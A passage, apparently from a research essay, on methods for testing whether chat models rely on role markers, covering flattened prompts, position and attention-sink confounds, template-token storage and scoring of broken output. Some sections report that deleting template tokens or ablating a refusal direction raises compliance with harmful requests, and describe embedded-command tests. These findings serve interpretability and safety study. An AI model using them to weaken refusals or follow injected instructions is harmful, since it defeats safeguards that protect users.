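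Flattening an ordinary prompt for this model would leave the instruction near the start and the user's text after it, so the model would probably behave as before. It would be roughly correct to conclude that this model makes little use of the markers, but a model like F would give the same result. Swapping the contents and moving the instruction showed what the fine-tuned model was doing because these changes made the cues conflict.

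### Prompts that separate the cues

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, tested whether language models use word order by including sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", where the words suggest one meaning and their order gives another. They trained probes to distinguish subjects from objects in BERT and GPT-2. On ordinary sentences, the probes did well even on the initial word embeddings, before any layer had processed the sentence. On sentences where the words and their order conflicted, the probes became accurate only in later layers. Ordinary sentences are much more common, so an average over all sentences would have hidden the models' use of word order.

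To test whether a model relies on role markers, the experimenter needs text that reads as if it came from one party but carries another party's marker. Suppose the system message tells an assistant to answer the user's questions but to repeat tool results word for word. A tool then returns "How long should I boil an egg?", which reads like a user's question. A model that follows the marker repeats the question, while one that follows the wording gives a cooking time. Nothing in the prompt is harmful, so a refusal can't confuse the result, and a simple text comparison is enough to score the response.

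A test in which the role marker and the style of the text conflict shows which cue has more influence, but the weaker cue can still affect the model. Image recognition research has the same problem with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that these pictures measure which cue dominates when the two disagree, not how much the model depends on each in ordinary pictures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that a model may prefer a cue in a conflict only because it is more conspicuous. Model E follows style 73 per cent of the time when style and marker conflict, yet the marker has a large effect on it. The experimenter can detect this effect by running the same text without a marker. Model E then follows style 98 per cent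 of the time, so the tool marker lowered the figure by 25 percentage points.

The alternative is to use neutral text, so that the marker is the only cue. Li and colleagues did this with a number-guessing game. Under the rules in the system message, one player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other tries to guess it. A setter who is waiting for a guess should reply "Go ahead". The conversation then includes a message whose writer claims to be the setter. If that message has the assistant's marker, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead", but if the same words have the user's marker, the model should guess a number.

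Four of the six models whose activations Li and colleagues edited could tell the two versions apart. The other two, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, failed in the trial games even though they could recognise their own messages when asked directly. They had the role information but didn't apply it, so failure on neutral text doesn't prove that a model ignores its markers either. Success on neutral text shows only that a model can use a marker when it has no other cues, and an ordinary conversation contains many other cues.

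Flattening the game would turn its two versions into the same string, so any reply would be right in only half of the games on average. A higher score in the structured version must therefore come from the markers or from other formatting that the template adds with them.

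## Changed token counts, positions and lost storage

Structured and flat prompts rarely differ only in role information. Deleting the markers also shortens the prompt, shifts the positions of the remaining text, changes the tokens on either side of each message, and removes places where the model may have stored intermediate results. Any of these changes could affect even a model that doesn't use roles.

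### Length, position and joins

Without its date lines, Meta's structured France prompt has 27 tokens. The start token is at position 0, the operator's instruction is at positions 5 to 9, the user's question is at 15 to 21, and the generation cue ends at 26. A flat version that keeps the start token and joins the messages with a blank line has 14 tokens, which moves the instruction to positions 1 to 5 and the question to 7 to 13.

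In Llama 3's format, each message has a four-token header before it and an end-of-turn token after it. The flat prompt removes these and puts one token between adjacent messages, so message number $k$ moves $4k$ places earlier. The instruction, which is the first message, moves four places, the question moves eight, and a hundredth message would move 400.

Llama models use rotary position encoding, in which the attention score between a token at position $i$ and an earlier one at position $j$ depends on

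$$q_i^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k_j.$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of numbers that the model computes from the two tokens, and $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between them. Shifting every token by the same amount would therefore change nothing, but deleting markers changes the distances. The last word of the instruction was six places before the first word of the question and is now two places before it. Most models can probably tolerate this. However, the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B described earlier treated an instruction as privileged only near the start of the prompt. In a model like that, deleting markers could strengthen an instruction by moving it closer to the start.

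Flattening the prompt also changes the tokens next to each message, and a single neighbouring token can affect what an attention head does. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise does almost nothing. The biggest such change is at the end of the prompt, because a model predicts the first word of its answer from its activations at the last token. That token is part of the generation cue in the structured prompt and a question mark in the flat one.

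### The first token

Many attention heads direct much of their attention to the first token of the prompt, whatever it is, and researchers call this token an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still attend to something, ideally a token that barely changes its output. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends to the start token when there is no apostrophe, and that token contributes so little that the head's output is close to zero.

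Some ablations delete the start token along with the role markers. The table shows the effect of deleting the start token from ordinary text. The sink rate is the percentage of heads that give the first token more than a threshold share of their attention, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for Llama and Mistral, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* provides those for the small models, which have about 120 million parameters. The two studies may use different thresholds, so the sink rates are comparable only within a row.

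| Model | Sink rate with start token | Sink rate without | Loss with start token | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7 | 89.4 | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.5 | 1.9 | 2.44 | 2.39 |
| Small model, start token always first in training | 90.8 | 0.05 | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Small model, no start token in training | 65.1 | 65.2 | 2.69 | 2.70 |

The same deletion made Mistral's predictions slightly better but made predictions much worse in a small model that had always seen a start token. The small model's loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. An experimenter who deleted the start token from a chat prompt might attribute the damage to missing roles.

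Removing the start token does Llama little harm because whatever token comes first becomes a new sink. From the third layer on, its sink rate was 95.4 per cent with or without the start token. Peng and colleagues explain that the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output tends to be larger than that of later tokens, which average over several. The next layers detect this and amplify it into a very large activation that points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is.

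In a flat prompt without a start token, the first word of the operator's instruction would become the attention sink, and the amplified signal would obscure most of the word's meaning. This would hardly matter for "You" in "You are a helpful assistant", but it could matter more for an instruction that begins with "Never". The practical risk is unclear, because the model could still pass the word's meaning to later words in the first two layers, and Peng and colleagues tested only web text of up to 64 tokens.

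Keeping the start token in both prompts avoids the problem. In a model that reads from left to right, the start token can't attend to anything after it, so its activations are identical in the two prompts and can't store anything about the conversation. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, mentions an argument that the sink encodes global information that affects the output. In a left-to-right text model, any such information would have to be the same for every prompt with that start token.

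### Results stored on template tokens

Later tokens in a prompt can collect information about earlier ones. An end-of-turn token follows a whole message, so it is a convenient place for the model to store a result.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found evidence that Gemma 3 27B stores a choice at the end-of-turn token. They asked the model to choose which of two tasks to complete, using 4,950 pairs from 100 tasks and presenting each pair in both orders. For each prompt, they then replaced the activations at the end-of-turn token with those from the run in the opposite order. The model's choice changed in 56.9 per cent of 9,611 cases, even though the words of the prompt stayed the same.

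That experiment swapped the activations at every layer. When Gilg and colleagues swapped them at one layer at a time, the choice almost never changed up to layer 24, changed more than half the time between layers 28 and 34, and almost never changed at layer 35. They could also control the choice by altering activations on the words of the tasks in layers 17 to 26. The model therefore seems to evaluate each task at the words that describe it, move the result to the end-of-turn token and finish using it by layer 35. The swap included the line break after the end-of-turn token, but in a pilot test the line break had no effect by itself.

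Gilg and colleagues then used 200 of the prompts to investigate what the token stores. The swap changed 84 per cent of choices in the ordinary version of this test, 75 per cent when the tasks had numbers instead of letters, and 31 per cent when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks. They conclude that the token records both the position of the chosen task and which task it was. The evidence that it records which task was chosen is weaker. If the model prefers the same task in both orders, copying that task's identity would leave its choice unchanged, and only a stored position would reverse it.

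They call the evidence for storage tentative, and it comes from one model. Still, the experiment didn't require the model to tell one party's text from another's, so losing the end-of-turn token might disturb a choice without confusing the model about roles. A swap also differs from a deletion because it gives the model wrong information instead of none. Without an end-of-turn token, the model might store its choice on the last full stop. An experimenter could test this by repeating the swap on the final token of the flat prompt.

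Refusals seem to depend on template tokens in a similar way. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They used the term "template region" for the tokens between the user's request and the reply, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one of exactly the same length in tokens. They then replaced activations $r$ from the harmful run with those from the harmless run and measured the change in the probability of complying, $P$:

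$$\mathrm{IE} = P(\text{comply} \mid x_{\text{harmful}},\, r = r_{\text{harmless}}) - P(\text{comply} \mid x_{\text{harmful}}).$$

Replacing activations in the template region raised compliance more than replacing those in the request. Because the paired requests had the same length, differences in token count or position can't explain this. But the template region also comes right before the reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary words in the same place would have had the same effect.

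*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that every model it tested refused fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were deleted. It also found that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the template tokens that follow. A model without those template tokens might therefore still represent a request as harmful but fail to refuse it. This could explain part of the rise in compliance that Budathoki and colleagues found on flat prompts, even if flattening caused no confusion about who was speaking.

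The assistant header can also collect such evidence in the middle of a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the header into partly generated responses. The header's activations distinguished harmful from harmless content much more clearly than those of the generated tokens, in models including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and gpt-oss. However, the header also names a role, and the word "assistant" may itself prompt the assessment, so this result doesn't separate the effect of storage from that of role information.

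### Extra tokens with no role

Tokens that name no role can improve a model's answers, so losing tokens may make the answers worse. In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) put a short tag after every sentence of the prompt, including the worked examples. They turned off chat templates for all the models they ran themselves. Across four models and four tests, the tags raised 14 of the 16 scores. Qwen2 7B improved from 73.9 to 81.7 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 38.1 to 50.6 per cent on the reading test DROP.

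To check whether the extra tokens alone were responsible, Liu and colleagues inserted the same number of tags at random places. Scores still rose, but by less, so some of the benefit came from having additional tokens and more of it from marking where sentences end. Role markers also mark boundaries, but only once per message. They may help less between long messages, because when Liu and colleagues placed tags at fixed intervals, intervals of 32 to 64 tokens worked better than 128.

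The gains may also come partly from tags in the models' answers, since the worked examples led the models to write with tags themselves. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B with tags, and its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU improved only when it wrote out its reasoning. When they took the answer directly from the model's probabilities, it scored slightly lower than a model fine-tuned without tags.

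They also tested what happens when a model loses tags it has learned to expect. The table gives percentage scores for models fine-tuned from the same Llama 3 8B base model.

| Fine-tuning and prompt | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| No tags in training or prompt | 72.5 | 48.5 |
| Tags in training and prompt | 74.9 | 54.3 |
| Tags in training, none in prompt | 71.4 | 50.9 |

Deleting the tags from the prompt lowered the model's score by about three and a half points on each test. On GSM8K, it then scored slightly below the model that had never seen tags. These tags carried no role information, but a flat-text ablation makes the same kind of deletion.

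Adding tokens can improve performance on one task and reduce it on another. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with an earlier method that adds ten "pause" tokens. The model scored about three points higher on GSM8K and three points lower on MMLU than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. An experimenter therefore needs to measure the effect of added tokens on the behaviour under study.

### Controls for the France prompt

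The table shows several ways to change one feature of the France prompt while keeping others fixed. Every version keeps the start token at position 0.

| Version | Tokens | Instruction | Question | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 27 | 5–9 | 15–21 | 26 |
| Flat | 14 | 1–5 | 7–13 | 13 |
| Flat, with original position numbers | 14 | 5–9 | 15–21 | 21 |
| Structured, with flat position numbers | 27 | 1–5 | 7–13 | 13 |
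| Neutral filler in place of markers | 27 | 5–9 | 15–21 | 26 |
| Unused reserved tokens in place of markers | 27 | 5–9 | 15–21 | 26 |
| Markers present, attention to them blocked | 27 | 5–9 | 15–21 | 26 |

**Position numbers.** Software for open-weight models usually lets the experimenter set each token's position number. The flat prompt's tokens can therefore keep their numbers from the structured prompt, including 14 for the blank line. Comparing this version with the ordinary flat prompt measures the effect of position alone. Keeping the numbers doesn't restore the lost storage or the generation cue, and it leaves gaps in the numbering unlike anything in the model's training. The answer would also start at position 22 instead of 27 unless the experimenter changes its starting number too.

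The reverse control keeps all 27 tokens but gives the messages the positions they have in the flat prompt. The four markers before the instruction share position 0 with the start token. Between the messages, four markers share position 5 with the last word of the instruction, and the blank line takes position 6. The five tokens after the question share position 13. If the model behaves the same on this version as on the structured prompt, the shift in position can't explain the effect of deleting the markers.

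Li and colleagues used this method on the empty reasoning block in Qwen3.8-27B's assistant messages, which pushes the text after it to later positions than in the user version. They gave the block's tokens the same position as the token before it, so the later text had the same positions in both versions. The probability that the model claimed its own message went from 79.5 per cent to 79.1 per cent. The shift in position therefore doesn't explain why deleting the block had such a large effect. They tested only one model and a shift of a few tokens, so the result may not hold for a shift of several hundred.

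**Neutral filler.** The experimenter can replace each of the 14 markers after the start token with an ordinary token that has little meaning. This preserves the prompt's length and token positions, and leaves tokens after each message where the model could store results. Sending the filler as token IDs is safer, because a tokenizer may merge a row of line breaks into a single token. But the model hasn't learned to store anything on these tokens, and groups of filler still show where each message begins and ends.

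To hide the boundaries, the experimenter could add 13 filler tokens to the flat prompt, right after the start token. The total would again be 27, but the instruction would move to positions 14 to 18 and the question to 20 to 26. No arrangement of filler can both hide the boundaries and keep every message in its original position. The choice of filler also matters. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, tags that looked like formatting improved the results more reliably than ordinary words such as "and".

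**Unused reserved tokens.** Llama 3's vocabulary contains reserved tokens with no assigned function. Putting the same one in all 14 places preserves the length and positions without naming any role, and the model is less likely to process it as part of a message. But the model has had little or no training on these tokens, so they may disrupt it for reasons unrelated to roles. Fine-tuning would give the model that training, as it did with the sentence tags, but the experimenter would then be testing a different model.

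**Blocking attention** to the markers leaves them in the prompt but stops other tokens from attending to them. If the block applies to every later token, the markers can't affect the rest of the computation. For the remaining text, this is the same as deleting the markers and keeping the original position numbers, so it adds no new control.

Li and colleagues applied such a block to two formatting tokens that gpt-oss's template adds to assistant messages. They also renumbered the later text as if those tokens were absent, which makes the test equivalent to an ordinary deletion. The rate at which gpt-oss-20b claimed its own messages fell from 77 to 61 per cent, while gpt-oss-120b's fell only from 97 to 94 per cent. With the two tokens blocked, the assistant and user versions of a message differed only in the role word, so the models' remaining ability to claim their own messages is good evidence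 of a role effect.

A partial block can test storage more directly. In the France prompt, the instruction and question would attend to the markers as usual, but the generation cue and the answer could not attend to any marker before the cue. The words could still carry role information, but results stored on those markers would no longer reach the answer directly. Some might reach it indirectly, because the question's words could still attend to the first end-of-turn token and carry information from it. The block also hides the markers' own labels.

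Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* how different a partial block can be from a deletion. They gave models four solved examples with readable labels such as "Article" and "Answer", followed by a new item to classify. The table shows Llama 33B's average accuracy on six tasks.

| Change to the solved examples | Accuracy |
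|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| New item can't attend to the content words | 80.1% |
| Content words deleted | 70.4% |
| New item can't attend to the labels | 48.9% |

Deleting the content words lowered performance by 11 points, but the new item didn't have to attend to them directly, because other tokens, including the labels, had already collected much of their information. These were readable labels in ordinary text, so a chat template's markers may not collect as much information.

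When Bai and colleagues deleted the labels from both the examples and the new item, accuracy fell to zero in every model they tested this way. Restoring only the last token of the prompt returned accuracy to its original level. The models could apparently still do the task but lacked the signal to answer. This is another reason to include the flat prompt with its generation cue restored. In the 14-token version of the France prompt, the cue would take positions 14 to 17.

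### Adding the role signal without the formatting

Li and colleagues also made the reverse edit mentioned earlier, giving a user message the internal signal of an assistant message. This changed no tokens, so the prompt kept the same length, positions and joins.

Qwen3.8-27B claimed the user's message as its own about 53 per cent of the time, up from 4 per cent, and gpt-oss-20b did so about 46 per cent of the time, up from zero. GLM-5.3-Flash's rate rose by only about 3 percentage points. Editing random directions had almost no effect on any of the three models.

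The edit used values from runs where the assistant message had its usual formatting, so the signal might have reflected the formatting as well as the role word. In the test that blocked gpt-oss's extra formatting tokens, however, the role word was enough for the models to identify most of their own messages as theirs, and replacing the signal with the user's values stopped them from doing so.

In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, these edits worked mainly through the tokens that close the message. The models apparently read the message's role from those tokens. Deleting an end-of-turn token can therefore remove role information, even though the token is the same for every role. No filler control can fully separate this loss of role information from the loss of storage.

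## Unfamiliar input and broken output

A flat prompt can keep every word in its original position and still be unlike anything the model saw in post-training. Google trained the first Gemma chat models on conversations that all had role markers. *Gemma* (2024) states, without giving measurements, that a prompt lacking this formatting can still produce coherent text but is "out-of-distribution", meaning outside the range of inputs the model learned from, and will very likely give worse results. If this is right, a model's behaviour might change on flat text because the format is unfamiliar, even if the model never used the markers to tell one party from another.

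### What a chat model does with unmarked text

The flat France prompt ends with "What is the capital of France?" Natural continuations include the answer "Paris", a list of quiz options, or a second question from the same user. A chat model learned to answer questions mostly from prompts with role markers, so without them it may continue the text as it would have after pretraining alone.

In the study of how models describe themselves, Maczan found signs that chat models partly return to their base models' habits when given plain text. For each of eight model pairs, Maczan averaged the activations in a middle layer and drew a line from the base model, at 0, to the chat model with its template, at 1. On plain text, all eight chat models fell between the two, at 0.38 on average. The line reflects every difference between the base model and the templated chat model, so it doesn't show which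 habits had returned.

It may be hard to detect when a model continues a flat prompt as the user. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested 11 open chat models by having each answer a question, then write the next user turn after a user marker. At temperature 0, most models almost never wrote a plausible reply to the answer. Qwen3.5-27B usually repeated the original question, while other models planned a response or carried on as the assistant. At temperature 1, 22 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's user turns on a school mathematics test reacted to the answer. A flat prompt has no user marker at the end, so the frequencies may differ, but the same kinds of text are likely to appear.

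### Deleting inputs from a trained model

Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem earlier. To find out which pixels a classifier uses, they blank some and measure the drop in accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of each image with its average colour values. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 per cent on normal images to 0.5 per cent on these. But new classifiers trained on images with the same damage scored 63.5 per cent, so the remaining tenth of the pixels evidently contained most of the necessary information. More than four-fifths of the original drop occurred because the first classifier had not been trained on such images.

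Text classifiers have a similar weakness. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways of removing the same randomly chosen tokens from a text, such as deleting them, replacing them with a mask token or blocking attention to them. Because the tokens were the same, any difference in accuracy came from the method. In one test with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, deletion left accuracy up to 4.7 points lower than blocking attention. Deletion also changes the positions of the remaining tokens, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. The researchers removed between 20 and 80 per cent of the tokens, which is more than a flat-text ablation removes from a long conversation.

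Hase and colleagues reject part of the argument from Hooker and colleagues. They write that for a single trained model there is "no ambiguity" about the cause of a drop in performance, because the experimenter changed the input and the output changed. If the new input had been familiar, they argue, the model would have been a different one, with different training.

Training data does little to determine how a model responds to inputs unlike any it has seen, so the response depends partly on accidents such as the model's random initial weights. This makes an ablation hard to interpret, because readers expect it to show what the model learned from training. The effect of removing role markers is real, and anyone who sends the model a flat prompt will encounter it, but it is doubtful that the effect measures how much the model relies on role information.

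### Retraining on flat text

An experimenter could remove the strangeness by fine-tuning the model on flat conversations before testing it. But this would show whether a model needs the markers to do the task, not whether the original model uses them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one whose behaviour they set out to explain, and *GANMEX* (2020) argues that retraining reveals more about the dataset than about a particular model.

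An artificial dataset in the study by Hooker and colleagues shows how far apart the two answers can be. Each example is a list of 16 numbers,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and the task is to tell whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four of the 16 numbers contain any trace of $z$. The large random disturbance $\eta$ affects all of them. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative numbers first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost nothing until the informative ones began to go.

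They treat the first result as a false alarm. Yet the formula implies that the original model did use those 12 numbers to determine the size of $\eta$ and subtract it. A retrained model can learn to subtract it using only the remaining four. The original model therefore depended on inputs that the task didn't require.

The same could happen with role markers. Model F, the invented model that follows the marker whenever there is one, might learn from flat conversations to judge everything by style. It would then do well without markers, even though the original model always followed them.

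Hase and colleagues propose training one model on each example together with a reduced copy of it. This lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on reduced text by up to 22.9 points. A chat model trained both with and without role markers would allow a fairer comparison between the two formats. But it would not be the model that people use, and training without markers might make it rely on them less.

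Retraining can also change the behaviour under study. Budathoki and colleagues distilled their three chat models in the "non-chat" format, which has readable headings. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, in per cent, before and after distillation.

| Model | Template, before | Non-chat, before | Template, after | Non-chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 35.4 | 29.8 | 33.3 |
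| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 17.8 | 14.3 | 34.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7 | 33.9 | 17.8 | 38.4 |

If unfamiliarity had caused the gap between formats, practice with the non-chat format should have narrowed it. But the gap grew from 6 to 21 points in Gemma and from 16 to 21 in Qwen. In Llama it shrank from 23 points to 4, mostly because the model became less safe with its template, so the smaller gap is not proof that Llama had merely needed practice.

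Training chat models without a template can also harm their general abilities. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that training on plain sentences strongly degraded instruction following, so the researchers put each sentence inside a user message instead.

### Why flat text is not neutral

Developers process the text in a pretraining corpus in different ways, so flat text is not the natural state of language before a chat template adds to it. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) traces some of these decisions. The developers of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, kept only lines ending in punctuation such as a full stop, which removed nearly all headings. Meta's developers stripped Markdown symbols from Llama 3's web data because they found that the symbols harmed performance. Newer collections use software that converts PDFs to text with headings and lists in Markdown.

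Freeburg looked for structural markup in 13 collections and found it in about 4 per cent of C4's documents, compared with 74 per cent of the PDF documents in Dolma 3 (69 per cent in a later check). Freeburg found no dataset documentation that reports such figures, so an experimenter usually can't look up what kind of plain text a model was trained on.

Freeburg also tested how this structure affects prediction, using five base models and passages from novels and essays. The chapter headings had Markdown symbols, had no symbols, or were missing. Removing the symbols made no detectable difference. Removing the headings made the later prose slightly harder for all five models to predict, lowering the probability of a four-letter word by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

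The result suggests that a short line on its own can signal a boundary whatever symbols surround it, although the test used chapter headings rather than role markers, and the models were not chat models. This supports deleting ChatML's role words along with its reserved tokens. Deleting both leaves abrupt, unannounced changes of speaker, which are probably rare in ordinary documents.

Some models have been trained on flat conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an experiment that added chat-formatted instructions to midtraining, a late stage of pretraining. The model's score on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 49.4 per cent to zero when the examples contained special tokens, but was 46.0 per cent when the same kind of template was written in ordinary text. The developers chose plain line breaks and left the special tokens for post-training. Poolside's models were instead trained on new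 chat tokens during midtraining, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). A flat conversation should therefore be more familiar to Olmo 3, which makes it a better subject for this kind of ablation.

### How broken output changes a score

Olmo 3 scored zero on GSM8K after it began writing special tokens in its answers. The developers attribute the drop mainly to grading software that could no longer find the answer, so the score does not mean that the model had lost its ability to do arithmetic. Scores for behaviour can fail in the same way, because an incoherent response neither carries out a harmful request nor refuses it, but a yes-or-no judge must count it as one or the other.

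Budathoki and colleagues had this problem when they edited activations in their distilled models. They removed a direction associated with refusal and expected the models to comply with more of the 40 harmful requests. Compliance rose from 25 to 62.5 per cent in Gemma and from 20 to 55 per cent in Qwen, but fell from 35 to 20 per cent in Llama. After the edit, nine of Llama's 40 responses were repetitive or off topic, compared with one before, and the judge counted them as safe. Here are Llama's results under three ways of treating the broken responses.

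| Broken responses | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe, as published | 14 of 40 (35.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |
| Left out | 14 of 39 (35.9%) | 8 of 31 (25.8%) |
| Count as compliance | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 17 of 40 (42.5%) |

Budathoki and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the loss of coherence. The second row suggests that this explains only part of the difference, although with so few responses the remaining 10 points could easily be due to chance. The third row shows that the data can't establish whether the edit made Llama safer or less safe.

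Broken output can also reverse the apparent effect of an intervention. When Maczan added the disclaimer direction at the strength used in the main experiment, 77 per cent of responses contained a disclaimer and 0.8 per cent were broken. At 1.5 times that strength, disclaimers fell to 65 per cent and broken responses rose to 15 per cent. At three times the strength, every response was broken and none had a disclaimer. Without a separate count of broken responses, adding the direction at this highest strength would seem to eliminate disclaimers.

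Other judges make the opposite mistake and count nonsense as compliance. One common method does this because it treats any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which this method found at least one success for every request after repeated attempts, while manual reading found one for about 42 per cent of requests. Model-based judges can make the same mistake. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two human raters both found 4 of 67 responses labelled harmful to be incoherent.

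It is hard to predict even whether a judge will overcount or undercount successful attacks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight evaluators on the same 1,040 responses, and the attack success rates they produced ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. HarmBench's classifier, which Budathoki and colleagues used to compare formats, missed 21 of the 48 responses that humans had labelled as successes and counted six others that humans had not.

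Budathoki and colleagues argue that comparisons within a benchmark remain consistent because the judge is always the same. That is true only if the judge makes the same errors in both formats. Suppose a model complies with 30 per cent of requests in either format, but the judge misses 10 per cent of the compliant answers in ordinary chat replies and 44 per cent of those in rambling continuations. The measured rates would be 27 and 17 per cent, and the 10-point difference would come entirely from the judge's errors.

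### What to record

Experimenters can prevent much of this confusion by labelling the form of each response before scoring its content. The table lists possible responses to the flat France prompt.

| Response | Label |
|---|---|
| "Paris." | Answer |
| "Paris. What is the capital of Spain?" | Answer, then an invented user turn |
| "And how many people live there?" | Continued user turn |
| "(a) Lyon (b) Paris (c) Nice" | Continued document |
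| "What is the capital of France? What is the capital of France?" | Degenerate output |
| "It's Paris, on the Seine", when the test accepts only one word | Unparseable answer |

The second response needs a rule for where the answer ends, because the model may never produce an end-of-turn token on flat text. A judge that reads everything up to the length limit could then score any turns the model invents after its answer along with the answer itself.

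A person or a more flexible grader should recheck unparseable answers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which used another kind of deletion test, reports that Llama's prompts had to end with the assistant header to get answers in the required form, but Mistral's did not. A strict grader could therefore find a format effect in one model and none in the other, even when both could answer the questions.

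The paper should report the share of each label in both formats and the main score with and without the broken responses. If a flat response is left out, its structured partner must be left out too, or the two averages will cover different conversations. The remaining conversations are the ones that the model handled well as flat text, so they may not be typical. Counting all the broken responses first one way and then the other, as in the table for Llama, shows how much the conclusion depends on them. People should also check a sample of the labels from each format without knowing which format each label came from.

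### Controls for unfamiliar input

Comparing a chat model with its base model can show how far the chat model has returned to its pretrained behavior. If the two behave alike on flat text, pretraining is a likely explanation. The comparison is harder to interpret when the base model already behaves like an assistant, as some do. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested six base models on mathematics questions with no template, and a judge recorded whether each response answered the question or continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, while DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. One reason may be that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included questions and answers written by earlier chat models, as *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) notes. If a Qwen2.5 chat model answers flat questions well, it may have learned to do so before it was trained on role markers.

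We often learn little from giving the base model a chat template. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes a base model that had not learned its family's turn markers, so it wrote the role labels as text and repeated them. The researchers then added another model's post-training to it. On 20 prompts with the unfamiliar template, 12 responses got stuck in loops and the score was 17.9. With the template from the added post-training, one response looped and the score was 60.8.

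**An unrelated task**, such as arithmetic, can reveal general damage. But arithmetic is a lenient control because models learn much of it from plain text in pretraining. They learn to refuse requests mainly in the chat format, so flattening could disrupt refusals and leave arithmetic intact, even if roles had nothing to do with either. A better control is a skill the model also learned in post-training, such as keeping to a word limit. In the weather example, the experimenter could replace the hidden order with a harmless sentence and check whether the model still reports the forecast. The control should allow answers of the same length as the main test and be hard enough that a damaged model would make mistakes.

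An experimenter can test how much the choice of separator matters by comparing several flat formats, with messages joined by a space, a line break or a blank line. If behaviour differs as much among these formats as between flat and structured prompts, the loss of role information is a poor explanation for the format effect. Similar behaviour across the flat formats is weaker evidence in favour of that explanation, since all of them may be equally unfamiliar to the model.

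A plain-text dialogue format is likely to be more familiar to the model than flat text. Researchers already prompt base models this way, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives templates that start each message with "User:" or "Assistant:". But these labels are role markers, so the prompt is no longer flat. If the model's normal behaviour returns, the cause could be the role names, the boundaries between messages or the final label that cues a reply. Numbering the messages instead would keep the boundaries but remove the role names.

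The experimenter also cannot assume that a dialogue format suits every model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 per cent on five mathematics tests with no template, but zero with a plain-text format that labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". That format also asked for tags around the reasoning and the answer, so the labels may not have caused the drop. The same format made the Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer the question.

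## Changing the marker instead of deleting it

Deleting a role marker removes both the name of the role and the boundary that shows where a message begins. An experimenter can separate the two effects by keeping the marker and changing only the role it names. In the weather example, the forecast with its hidden order would keep its message-start and message-end tokens, but its role word would change from "tool" to "user". If both words are single tokens, the prompt keeps the same length, token positions and boundaries, so any change in behaviour comes from the role word.

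Another version of the prompt, with a meaningless word where the role name should be, shows what the boundary does by itself. If $s_i(z)$ is that version of conversation $i$, the format effect splits into two parts:

$$F(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[Y(s_i(r)) - Y(s_i(z))\bigr] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[Y(s_i(z)) - Y(f_i)\bigr].$$

The left-hand sum measures the effect of naming the role, and the right-hand sum measures the effect of everything else the markers add, such as boundaries and extra tokens. Model B, one of the invented models, followed an embedded command 10 per cent of the time under a user or tool label and 60 per cent of the time in flat text. If it also followed the command 10 per cent of the time under a meaningless label, the boundary and other formatting would explain the whole format effect. A rate of 60 per cent would suggest that the model relies on a familiar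 role name, though it could also mean that the meaningless label had disrupted the model.

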